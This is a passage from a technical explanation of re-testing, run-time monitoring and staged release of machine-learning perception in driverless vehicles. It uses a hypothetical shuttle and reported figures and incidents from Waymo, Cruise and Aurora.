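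Comparing two versions takes less labelling than measuring each separately, because cases with the same output cannot contribute to the difference. In the shuttle's test, only 80 cases changed, and 50 of these changes were improvements. If the two detectors were equally good, 50 or more improvements would occur in less than 2% of such tests. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that reuse their benchmarks, writes the improvement as

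(2*q* − 1) × *d*,

where *d* is the share of cases that changed and *q* the share of those changes that were for the better. Here that is (2 × 0.625 − 1) × 0.8% = 0.2 points, and the paper derives a lower confidence limit for the improvement from the same two numbers.

Renggli and colleagues use this idea to reduce the number of labels they need. Developers can find the changed cases without labels by running both models and comparing their outputs. If at most 10% of the outputs change, about 2,200 labels are enough for a single comparison that measures the difference to within one point with 99.99% confidence. For 32 comparisons with feedback in between, the same formula gives about 6,800. The team tested the system on eight successive models from a competition in recognising emotions in text. The standard calculation required 44,268 test cases for a tolerance of two points, but their method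 needed only the 5,509 available and selected the model with the best test accuracy.

This is a sound way to protect an average, but like any random sample it doesn't protect the rare classes.

### Evidence that survives a change

When only the detector has changed, the developers can keep their tests of the brakes and the laser scanner, as long as the new detector doesn't slow down the computer they share. The list of factors, the frequency of each class and the estimated chance of meeting a new one also remain valid, because they describe the town. The developers can reuse their recordings by running the new detector on them. This shows whether it would have found each person, but not how the person would have reacted if the shuttle had braked earlier.

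Results that depend on the old detector's behaviour do not apply to the new one. These include its test results and any searches that found no further weaknesses. They also include part of the evidence for the simulator. If the developers showed that the old detector made the same mistakes in simulated pictures as in real ones, they have to show this again for the new detector, because it may rely on details that the simulator draws badly.

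When the model or the domain changes, the most serious loss is the record of failure-free mileage. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, explain that under IEC 61508 such experience counts only for an identical system in identical conditions. They find this too strict, since small changes can ruin a system but seldom do. They propose counting the old record if developers can justify a stated confidence that the new version is no worse.

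One possible justification is that the new system is identical except for the removal of known defects. The negative flips show that a retrained detector does not fit this description well. Another is that developers have only added protection. For example, the shuttle could run both detectors and brake if either detects a person. It would then find everyone the old detector found, but it would need more computing and make more unnecessary stops, which can hurt standing passengers. Sheng and Lu tried a version that needs less computing with language models, sending only the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. Only one of three trials showed a clear gain, because the old model also gave wrong answers to some questions that the new one had answered correctly.

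Even a well-founded claim of "no worse" has a limited effect. Suppose assessors are 90% confident that each version causes at most one fatal accident in 10 billion miles, and 95% confident that the new version is no worse than the old. They want 95% confidence that the new version causes at most one in 100 million. Salako and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method described earlier, and their formula gives these distances:

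| Failure-free miles of the old version | Failure-free miles the new version needs |
|---|---|
| none | 81 million |
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 5 billion | 62 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

Without evidence from an old version, the new one would need 75 million miles. The old record therefore helps a lot at first, then less, and finally does harm, as in the example of winter and summer. If the assessors are only 80% confident that the new version is no worse, the old miles do not reduce the requirement.

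Salako and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on how often similar changes have made systems worse. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one retraining in 20 makes the shuttle worse, the developers would need a record of 59 retrainings, none of which made it worse. Few teams have such a record, so for most retrained detectors the count of failure-free miles should restart at zero.

### Tracing a change through the safety argument

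A safety argument for a real vehicle may rest on hundreds of pieces of evidence, and someone has to find the ones that a change affects. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a partly automatic method for this change-impact analysis. The method starts from a safety case drawn as a tree, with the overall claim at the top and the evidence and assumptions at the ends of the branches. Engineers tag each piece of evidence with terms such as "braking distance" and, where possible, express it as a measurement or a logical formula. When something changes, they search for the relevant tags, and software recalculates the formulas.

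Their example is a driverless factory vehicle that uses a camera for emergency braking. Its safety case treats false alarms as a nuisance rather than a danger, on the assumption that anything driving behind the vehicle keeps at least its own braking distance. That assumption may be false in another factory with heavier vehicles, and engineers would find it by searching for "braking distance".

Suppose the shuttle's operator asks to raise the speed in light rain from 16 to 18 km/h. One formula in the safety case requires the shuttle to stop within 6.4 metres, the true distance to the person with the crate when the camera reports 8 metres. The shuttle needs 6.2 metres to stop at 16 km/h but 7.5 metres at 18 km/h, so the software would mark the evidence as invalid without any new tests.

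Cheng and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. If all the evidence remains valid, engineers update the stored values and close the task, perhaps after repeating some tests in case the argument has gaps. If some evidence has become invalid, they try to restore it, for instance by collecting more data. If the argument no longer fits the system, people have to restructure the argument. This happens when engineers replace a network that draws boxes around objects with one that labels every pixel, because the new network can fail in different ways.

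The team built a prototype but did not measure how many affected items it finds or misses. The method should work best for changes with a definite physical effect, such as a new speed. Retraining is harder, because it can change the detector's behaviour anywhere, and a search for "detector" would return most of the safety case. A search also cannot find an assumption that nobody has written down.

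### Changes approved in advance

Manufacturers of medical devices face a similar problem, since they may need a new approval when they improve an approved device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of devices with machine-learning functions submit a predetermined change control plan with their application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new application, as long as the manufacturer follows the plan. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA finalised guidance on them for AI-enabled software two years later.

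The guidance asks the manufacturer to describe the intended modifications, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the data and acceptance criteria, and assess their benefits and risks. A plan for the shuttle might permit retraining on more pictures of low sun, within the existing domain, if the new detector meets the old criteria in every class and fails no more than a stated number of the cases that the old one passed. The plan could also limit how often developers use the locked test set.

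Planning changes in advance has the advantage that developers commit to criteria before they know the results. But a plan can cover only changes that somebody has foreseen. Volvo could have planned to retrain its system on more pictures of moose, but it could hardly have planned to replace its method of estimating distance because of kangaroos.

### The minimum re-test

How much testing to repeat depends on whether the developers have changed the detector or the permitted domain, or whether the town itself has changed. The minimums below follow from the arguments above and are not taken from a standard.

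| Change | Minimum re-test |
|---|---|
| New detector, same domain | all classes on the list, compared case by case with the old detector; all known failures; a new search for failures; a fresh random sample from the domain; the complete shuttle in its critical manoeuvres |
| Same detector, larger domain | all new classes, including combinations of new and old values; the old assumptions under the new conditions; the monitors and the simulator under the new conditions; a random sample from the added domain |
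| Same detector and domain, changed town | a recent random sample; any class that is new or looks different |

After retraining, the developers can't limit themselves to low sun, because a flip can occur in any class.

When the developers extend the domain but keep the same detector, its results for the old classes remain valid, and most of the work is on the new classes. But they also have to re-examine the old assumptions, as in the case of the person with the crate. If both the detector and the domain have to change, they re-test for each change in a separate increment.

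A drifting environment is different because nobody decides to change it, and the developers may not notice the change. The necessary check, which Renggli and colleagues describe as the reverse of their own procedure, tests one fixed model on a series of new test sets. To confirm every month for a year that the miss rate is below 1%, with a 5% total risk of error, the developers need 546 recent encounters each month, all without a miss.

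Sometimes they need no new tests, only new weights. Suppose the detector misses 2% of people at dusk and 0.2% by day, and dusk accounts for 10% of encounters. The overall miss rate is 0.38%. If later opening hours in the shops raise the share of dusk encounters to 25%, the rate becomes

0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 0.2% = 0.65%,

and a claim of "below 0.5%" is no longer true, although the detector performs exactly as before in both conditions. Re-weighting is valid only while the miss rate within each class stays the same. If people start wearing dark winter coats at dusk, the 2% is itself out of date, and the developers have to test that class again.

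## Detecting untested conditions during operation

The shuttle will encounter people and conditions that no test included, however often the developers re-test it. They can accept this if the shuttle detects that it has left the tested conditions and can then reach a safe state, for instance by stopping. To detect this, it needs run-time monitors, which check during operation whether the conditions assumed in testing still hold. *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (2023) describes such detection as one of the safety mechanisms that can compensate for a network's weaknesses.

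The arrangement fails if the alarm comes too late or if the system cannot reach a safe state. A shuttle at 18 km/h can stop within a few metres, but an aircraft about to land cannot. The arrangement also fails if the shuttle stops whenever there is any doubt. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) rules out "always brake and stop" as a trivial solution and calls for a corrected system to interfere as little as possible.

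*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a European traffic-sign detector to show how a system can encounter inputs it has not been shown to handle. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data contain few examples of it. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that was in the training data. Checking the vehicle's location can catch only the first problem, so developers combine several kinds of monitor.

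### What the monitors measure

| Monitor | Input | Threshold | Response of the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain check | rain gauge, light sensor, position, clock | limits of the ODD, with a margin | returns to the depot |
| Out-of-distribution detector | camera picture, or activations inside the network | a score that most familiar pictures stay below | slows down and relies on the scanner |
| Uncertainty estimate | the network's confidence, or several outputs for one picture | lowest acceptable confidence or agreement | slows down until the value recovers |
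| Cross-check | camera and laser scanner | largest acceptable difference | uses the shorter distance, or stops |

A domain check compares measurements with written limits. Its rules are simple enough for engineers to verify and certify, as Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. The alarm must come before a limit is reached because the response takes time. Suppose the shuttle may run in rain of up to 2.5 mm/h and needs five minutes to reach its depot. If rain can intensify by 0.2 mm/h every minute, the alarm has to come at 1.5 mm/h.

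An out-of-distribution detector measures how much an input differs from the training data. A simple version calculates a picture's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and raises an alarm if any value falls among the most extreme 1% of the training pictures. Other versions use the activations inside the network. One records the range of each activation over the training examples and raises an alarm outside that range. Another calculates the Mahalanobis distance

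*D*² = (*e* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*e* − *μ*),

where *e* is the list of activations for the new picture, *μ* their average for the nearest known class, and Σ describes how much they usually vary. If two unrelated activations have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a deviation of 2 counts as one unit in the first and four in the second.

Uncertainty estimates come from the network's output, and the simplest is the confidence score it gives with each answer. Developers can also run several networks, or run one network repeatedly with some neurons switched off at random, and measure how much the answers differ. In pedestrian detection, confidence scores don't help when the detector misses someone, because it gives scores only for the objects it reports. Running several networks can still reveal the miss if one of them detects the person.

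A cross-check needs a second source of information. The shuttle's scanner already checks the camera's distance estimates, but it can only confirm that something is there. Dario and colleagues note that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to a deep network, so the shuttle has no independent way to check whether the object is a pedestrian. Detecting novelty in the scanner's own data is also less developed. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) reports relatively little research on it and no dedicated benchmark. Developers can, however, compare successive pictures to find missed detections, since a person who disappears for a tenth of a second is probably still in the street.

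### Unnoticed encounters and needless stops

Let *N* be the number of encounters, *u* the share that is untested, *r* the monitor's detection rate for untested encounters and *f* its false-alarm rate for tested ones. Then

unnoticed encounters = *N* × *u* × (1 − *r*),

needless stops = *N* × (1 − *u*) × *f*.

The shuttle's developers estimated that 0.4% of encounters belong to classes they have never seen. At that rate, 40 of the 10,000 encounters in 20 weeks of service would belong to untested classes.

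| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Unnoticed encounters | Needless stops | Share of alarms that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 8 | 100 | 24% |
| 80% | 5% | 8 | 498 | 6% |
| 95% | 5% | 2 | 498 | 7% |
| 40% | 5% | 24 | 498 | 3% |

In the first row, the shuttle stops needlessly five times a week, and the monitor misses one untested encounter every two and a half weeks. Three out of four alarms are false even though the false-alarm rate is only 1%, because tested encounters are much more common than untested ones. Developers can usually raise the detection rate by lowering the threshold, but this also causes more needless stops. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore evaluates a monitor by how much it reduces availability as well as how much it improves safety.

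These rates apply to whole encounters, but many monitors check single pictures. Suppose a monitor wrongly rejects 1% of pictures at random, and an encounter lasts five seconds with ten pictures a second. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. The developers can require three rejected pictures in a row before raising an alarm. This delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds, in which the shuttle travels another metre.

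The number of unnoticed encounters also doesn't show how many people the monitor protects. If the detector misses one in ten people in untested encounters, it misses four of the 40. If the monitor's failures are unrelated to the detector's, about 0.8 of these four misses would go unnoticed on average. But if both depend on the same activations, all four could be among the eight encounters that raised no alarm, and the monitor would have protected none of those four people.

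### Benchmark results

The last row of the table is close to what researchers measure for common methods. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar pictures. On average, confidence-based scores also accepted over 60% of novel pictures.

Li and colleagues attribute this to training, which rewards a classifier only for learning features that separate its own categories. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks therefore need not learn how cats differ from dogs. When they tested such a network on pictures of dogs, the Mahalanobis distance scored an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that the monitor gives a random novel picture a higher novelty score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A pedestrian detector learns to separate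 people from a very varied background, so its figures may differ, but its training does just as little to reward features that distinguish an unusual pedestrian from a usual one.

Three remedies helped only in part. The team estimated the uncertainty about a network's parameters, but this estimate became less useful for finding novel pictures as the training data grew, because more data reduced that uncertainty. They also gave a network an extra "unseen" category, trained on cups and skyscrapers. The network recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but often failed with hamsters and mice, which are more like the porcupines in its familiar categories. Larger networks did better, but even the largest network's features couldn't fully separate familiar pictures from novel ones.

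Benchmark scores also depend on how carefully the benchmark was built. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one set of supposedly novel images contained a category from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326, worse than guessing, to 0.911.

Dario and colleagues tested monitors on a task closer to the shuttle's, finding the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. Their network erred on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic pictures. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the ODD, a second checked the four picture properties, and a third checked the network's activations. The percentages below follow from their results.

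| Monitor | Errors caught | Pictures rejected | Error rate in accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain check | 23% | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| Picture properties | 20% | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| Activations | 20% | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 40.8% | 17.7% |

A monitor that rejected 20% of the pictures at random would also catch about 20% of the errors. The first two monitors did hardly better than that, while the third caught nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would. Together, the three caught almost half the errors but needlessly rejected 31% of all pictures. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. They chose simple methods to illustrate a framework, so these results are not the best that monitors can achieve.

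When the pictures were altered with strong noise or strong defocus, the monitor of picture properties caught every error, but only by rejecting every picture. In the thickest fog, the network was still right on 71% of pictures, but the monitor rejected 95%. A moderate frosted blur nearly doubled the network's error rate to 39%, and the monitor caught only 16% of these errors. A monitor can therefore reject too many pictures under one change and miss most errors under another, and averaging the results over all changes would hide both problems.

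### Novelty and error

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should predict whether the network is wrong, not whether the input is novel. Whether the network is wrong depends on the network as well as the image. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly, and want monitors to reject everything outside that scope.

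To show the difference, they simulated a perfect novelty detector using the true labels of 27 novel data sets with two types of network. When the novel pictures showed unknown categories, the network was bound to misclassify them all, and the detector rejected every one. It still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most of these tests, because the network also made errors on familiar pictures. With altered pictures, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. In one example, brightening the pictures reduced a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, so rejecting all the brightened pictures would discard four correct answers for each wrong one.

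Their argument is convincing for a monitor that decides whether to trust a single output, but a coverage claim also requires evidence for the current conditions. If heavy rain begins, an error-predicting monitor may indicate that the detector is working well, but nobody has tested either one in heavy rain. The shuttle should return to its depot even if the detector has found everyone so far. Developers therefore need domain checks to keep the shuttle within the conditions their evidence covers, and error predictors to judge individual outputs within those conditions.

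### Uncertainty that depends on the conditions

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, connect the two kinds of information for a self-parking car. They start from a hazard, such as failing to detect an obstacle, and trace its possible causes back to measurable conditions, including rain, fog, light and speed. They turn this tree of causes into a Bayesian network and add the detector's own uncertainty and the quality of its training data and tests. While the car is moving, its sensors supply the current conditions, and the Bayesian network calculates how much confidence to place in the detector.

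A simplified calculation for the shuttle shows why the conditions matter. Suppose the detector misses 0.2% of people by day and 2% at dusk. An uncertainty signal appears in half the encounters with a miss and in 5% of the others. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a miss when the signal appears is

0.002 × 0.5 / (0.002 × 0.5 + 0.998 × 0.05) ≈ 2%

by day. The same calculation gives 17% at dusk. If the developers want the shuttle to slow down when the probability exceeds 10%, it should respond to the signal at dusk and ignore it by day. A fixed threshold on the signal can't make this distinction.

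The method is a proof of concept, and experts supply the first set of probabilities. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also refine the limits of the domain automatically, with an algorithm that learns rules from simulated runs that went well or badly. Under one rule, fast driving in heavy rain is acceptable when visibility is at most about 2.6 kilometres, but under the next it is unacceptable when visibility is better. This is probably an accident of the simulated sample, and an engineer should check such rules before a monitor enforces them.

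### Testing a monitor for the unknown

A monitor used to make up for missing tests is supposed to detect conditions that nobody anticipated, but developers can test it only on conditions they have thought of. Road-scene benchmarks, for example, contain animals, unusual vehicles, boxes and debris. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes training a detector for such objects by pasting objects from other photographs into street scenes. Good results on these benchmarks show that the detector can find objects of this kind, but not that it would react to a pedestrian whose feet are hidden.

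Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, measured how much prior knowledge of a threat improves its detection. They set thresholds for 24 monitors and tested them on nine threats, including unknown categories, blur and adversarial attacks. The thresholds worked best when the team had tuned them on examples of the threat being tested. Examples of the eight other threats didn't make up for missing ones. Thresholds based on familiar images alone did better than thresholds tuned on those other threats on one performance measure, and there was no significant difference on another. A high detection rate may therefore reflect a threshold tuned on the same kind of threat that appears in the test.

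Developers can leave one known novelty out of the tuning, as Dang and colleagues did, and use the monitor's result on it as a more realistic estimate of how well it detects novelties it wasn't tuned on. They can also rely on domain checks where possible. For example, a rain gauge measures a known quantity, so engineers can test it over its whole range without having to imagine new conditions, but it covers only rain.

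Using several different monitors can also help, because one may detect a condition that another misses. The runway experiment gives some support for this. Its three monitors together caught 48% of errors, close to the roughly 51% expected if they had caught errors independently of each other. But their false alarms also added up. Monitors have to use different information for this to work. Li and colleagues found no consistent improvement from combining activation-based and confidence-based scores, since both came from the same network.

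The developers can also measure the monitor in service. They can count false alarms by checking every alarm. Missed novelties raise no alarm, so people have to review a random sample of the silent encounters to estimate how many there are. The first row of the shuttle's table has 132 alarms and 9,868 silent encounters. Suppose reviewers confirm 32 of the alarms and find nothing new in 1,000 silent encounters. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of all silent encounters, or about 30, could still be untested. The detection rate could be as low as 32 / (32 + 30), or 52%, so to be cautious, the developers should use that figure in the safety argument instead of the 80% from known novelties.

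Even this check depends on what the reviewers notice. They will recognise a person on an unfamiliar vehicle, but may see nothing unusual in a condition that affects only the network. The circularity objection therefore still holds for unknown factors, and developers need other protection against them, such as low speed.

### From alarms to the next increment

Hodge and colleagues recommend planning the response to alarms before deployment. The plan should specify the immediate action, how people assess the alarm's effect, and how they correct the cause. The system should also log any violation of its safety requirements, because a violation could invalidate the safety case.

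For the shuttle, 132 alarms in 20 weeks are few enough for people to examine individually. For each alarm, the log should contain the pictures, scanner data, conditions, monitor's score and software version, so that the developers can decide what the alarm means.

| Finding | Next step |
|---|---|
| Familiar encounter, detector correct | keep it as an example for adjusting the monitor |
| Familiar encounter, detector wrong | look for similar misses and a common cause |
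| New value or factor | extend the list and plan tests for it |
| Conditions outside the ODD | find out why the shuttle was there, and check the margin |

Suppose 20 of the 32 justified alarms involve people on kick scooters. The developers add kick scooter riders to the list and start an increment to test the detector on them. They can't calculate a miss rate from the 20 logged encounters, just as they can't from failures found by a search, so they need other encounters with riders, including ones that raised no alarm. If the detector fails the test, they can retrain it or restrict the shuttle to streets where kick scooters are banned.

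The number of alarms per week is also useful. The shuttle normally has six or seven. If alarms arrive independently at that rate, 15 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one week in 200, so the developers should then look for a change in the town or a dirty camera. A fall is harder to interpret, because the shuttle may be meeting fewer unfamiliar conditions or the monitor may have become less sensitive.

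When the developers finish the increment, they also have to update the monitor. Kick scooters should no longer raise an alarm if the detector has passed its tests with them. Retraining the detector changes its activations and errors, so the developers must then refit any monitor that depends on either and measure the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates again before release.

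## Releasing in stages and learning from operation

Even after a new version of the shuttle passes its tests, the developers can only predict how it will perform in the town. They can limit the harm from a wrong prediction by exposing few people to the new version at first and comparing the results with their prediction before they extend the release.

### The usual order of stages

Operators of driverless vehicles follow roughly the same order, and continue the earlier kinds of testing alongside the later ones.

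| Stage | Who is newly exposed | Evidence that should open the next gate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | nobody | acceptable results in all known scenarios |
| Closed track | test staff | the real vehicle senses, brakes and steers as it did in simulation |
| Public roads with a safety driver | other road users, with a person ready to intervene | predicted collision rates that meet the benchmark without the driver's help |
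| Driverless, with staff as passengers | other road users without that protection | observed performance matches the prediction; remote help and vehicle recovery work |
| Driverless, with public passengers | passengers | a good record at limited mileage |
| New city, weather or type of road | people in the new surroundings | a fresh review for those surroundings |

The last column is a synthesis, since companies rarely publish their thresholds. According to *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering* (2022), Waymo's engineers use simulation to test performance safely, tracks to test both basic and rare scenarios, and public roads to discover new scenarios, which they can then add to the track tests. The process took many years. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that the company's cars had driven over 20 million miles since 2009, mostly with a trained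 operator at the wheel. Waymo made its first driverless trip on public roads in 2015, and in 2020 it was still expanding its driverless service around Phoenix. It has since announced passenger service in 14 cities.

Aurora, which operates driverless trucks in the United States, groups the claims in its published safety case under five headings: the truck must be proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. It began driverless deliveries in spring 2025 on a single route, between Dallas and Houston. The trucks drove only by day at first, and Aurora added night driving that summer. Within weeks of the launch, the truck's manufacturer asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, although it considered the person unnecessary for safety. A company may therefore have to return to an earlier stage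 for reasons unrelated to its own tests.

Regulators also require approvals before a service can expand. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the operating domain, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) authorises passenger service. For Waymo's expansion to San José, the DMV first accepted the new domain, and CPUC (2025) then approved an updated passenger safety plan. New operators must also attest to 30 days of experience on the state's roads. In January 2026, the commission asked whether operators should repeat this attestation when they change their domain. Waymo (2026) opposed this, arguing that its vehicles already had the necessary experience. But a few months later, Waymo had trouble with motorway roadworks, which showed that experience on city streets does not necessarily carry over to other roads.

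### Waymo's release criteria

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains that each of Waymo's readiness reviews applies to one combination of vehicle, supporting operations, domain and intended scale. Waymo treats each review's result as a prediction and expects to need several years of driving before crash statistics give it high confidence.

A later paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), sets out the twelve criteria the company uses in these reviews.

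| Criterion | What the reviewers look for |
|---|---|
| System safety | completed hazard analyses and verified remedies |
| Cybersecurity | an assessment of known weaknesses, with remedies for the serious ones |
| Verification and validation | a passed check for every requirement, or an assessment of the risk if one is missing |
| Collision avoidance | results at least as good as a reference driver's in conflicts that others cause |
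| Predicted collision risk | collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | acceptable rates of improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | minimum scores for groups of scenarios, and acceptable rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | a combined review of all results for pedestrians, cyclists and riders |
| High severity | coverage of foreseeable scenarios that could cause serious injury, and the rate at which new ones appear |
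| Conservative severity estimates | a decision on every reported bug, assuming the worst plausible harm |
| Risk management | review of the remaining risks, within time limits |
| Field safety | continuous monitoring, with the power to suspend service |

For collision avoidance, Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the conflict. The high-severity criterion resembles the missing-mass estimate because reviewers ask how often new dangerous scenarios still appear.

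Waymo weighs the twelve results qualitatively because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet combine such varied risks into a single score. The specialists responsible for each method propose targets and report results, a steering committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The company fixes or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation. The paper doesn't include the targets, so an outsider can see what Waymo measures but can't tell how strict the targets are. The company also admits in Waymo (2025) that the industry has no consensus on how to determine readiness.

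The board also decides how to release an approved version. It can leave a difficult condition such as dense fog out of the domain, introduce the version to part of the fleet first, cap the total mileage, and divide that mileage between cities. If two cities are both within the permitted range of rainfall but one gets much more heavy rain, the board can allow fewer miles there.

### Silent testing and unusual events

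Developers can test a new version before it controls any vehicle, as in the cycle that Ullrich and colleagues proposed. The old version drives while the new one receives the same sensor data and records what it would have done.

Suppose the shuttle's new detector runs silently for four weeks and 2,000 encounters, and disagrees with the old detector in 16 of them. Reviewers find that the new detector was right in ten and the old one in six, so they examine those six for a common cause. They also need to review a random sample of the other encounters, because the detectors don't disagree when both miss a person.

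Silent testing works well for a detector but less well for the software that chooses the vehicle's movements. As with replayed recordings, developers can't observe how a pedestrian would have reacted if the new version had braked earlier, so they have to simulate the reaction. Waymo's collision prediction likewise combines real events with simulated alternatives.

A large fleet records far more than people can watch. Waymo says its cars drive over 4 million miles a week. At an average of 15 miles per hour, that is about 270,000 hours of driving, and watching it all would take about 6,700 people working full-time. Software must select the events worth reviewing. It can look for hard braking, alarms from runtime monitors, requests for remote help, differences between the outputs of software versions, or scenes whose features differ from everything on record.

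Suppose a fleet has a million encounters a week, and 100 of them involve unknown faults. A selection rule selects 80 of these and 4,920 harmless encounters. Reviewers have 5,000 cases to examine instead of a million, but they will not see the other 20 faults. If those 20 have a different cause, such as a person whom no sensor detected, using the same rule for more weeks won't reveal it. Developers can partly compensate by watching rates across the whole fleet, because a small rise in one kind of event may reveal a fault that looks unremarkable in any single recording.

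### The crash record

Waymo has the longest record of driverless passenger service. *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (CleanTechnica, 2026) quotes the company's own analysis of more than 220 million miles up to March 2026, which compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, regardless of fault. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) also gives the differences in absolute numbers. The last two columns below follow from these figures.

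| Outcome | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Expected with human drivers | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 94% | 45 | about 48 | about 3 |
| Airbag deployment | 82% | 306 | about 373 | about 67 |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 707 | about 862 | about 155 |

The result for serious injuries is based on about three crashes. If the expected number of 48 crashes is correct and only chance affects the observed number, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 82% to 99%. Even an 82% reduction would be a large improvement.

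The peer-reviewed evidence covers fewer miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a study by Waymo researchers, analyses 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than in the human benchmark (confidence interval 87% to 99%). For crashes with an airbag deployment, the reduction was 91% (76% to 98%).

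Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Compared only with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles alone are unlikely to explain the difference. However, Waymo took part in this research too.

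*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does not require mileage data because it compares the mix of crash types across all companies that reported driverless crashes to the federal regulator. Its results agree with the reductions at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes, but the method does not measure how often crashes occur.

The comparison with human drivers on Waymo's safety page covers only surface streets, so it is not evidence about motorways. It also combines many software versions, and a fault that exists for a few weeks hardly changes the average. For deaths alone, 220 million miles is still less than the 275 million fatality-free miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The record is good evidence that Waymo's cars have been in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been in the same places, but much weaker evidence about the next release or a new kind of road.

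### Incidents as tests of the process

Incidents show whether the process finds and corrects what the developers missed. The companies don't publish their lists of test conditions, so the second column below gives an inference, based on the vehicles' behaviour and the official reports, about whether the developers had considered each condition.

| Incident | Had the developers considered it? | What revealed it | Time to a fix or restriction | Did the first fix generalise? |
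|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | collisions yes, a person under the car apparently not | a serious injury | 22 days until the DMV suspended the permits | untested in driverless service |
| Waymo and school buses, autumn 2025 | yes | field monitoring, then a rising rate | 56 days until all cars had the update | not to wrong remote advice |
| San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | dark traffic lights yes, the overload apparently not | a surge in requests and emergency calls | about 55 minutes from overload to suspension | unknown |
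| Flooded road, April 2026 | yes | one empty car that did not stop | same day | final remedy pending in May |
| Motorway roadworks, April and May 2026 | yes | six events in Phoenix, then seven in the Bay Area | restrictions after each group of events | no |

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over can be a sensible response to a minor collision, but here it made her injuries worse. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and estimated that a similar collision could occur once every 10 to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need to drive 30 million miles without such a collision to rule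 out even the higher of those rates. Test driving was therefore unlikely to reveal the problem, but the developers could have asked in advance when pulling over would be dangerous. The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits partly because, in its view, the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise did not resume driverless service before General Motors ended the robotaxi programme.

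*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes a fault caused by a software update. The cars already had a function for getting out of the way of buses, and a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted the behaviour of others. After the change, some cars stopped for a school bus, wrongly concluded that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. This is the whole-vehicle equivalent of a negative flip, in which a new version gets wrong something the old version got right.

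The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September. A gradual rollout can miss such a fault because a small part of the fleet meets few school buses. Suppose the whole fleet meets 200 school buses a day and the fault appears in one encounter out of 300. With the release on 5% of the cars, the first event would occur after 30 days on average, compared with a day and a half across the whole fleet. Developers should therefore base the length of each stage on the number of relevant encounters as well as on total mileage.

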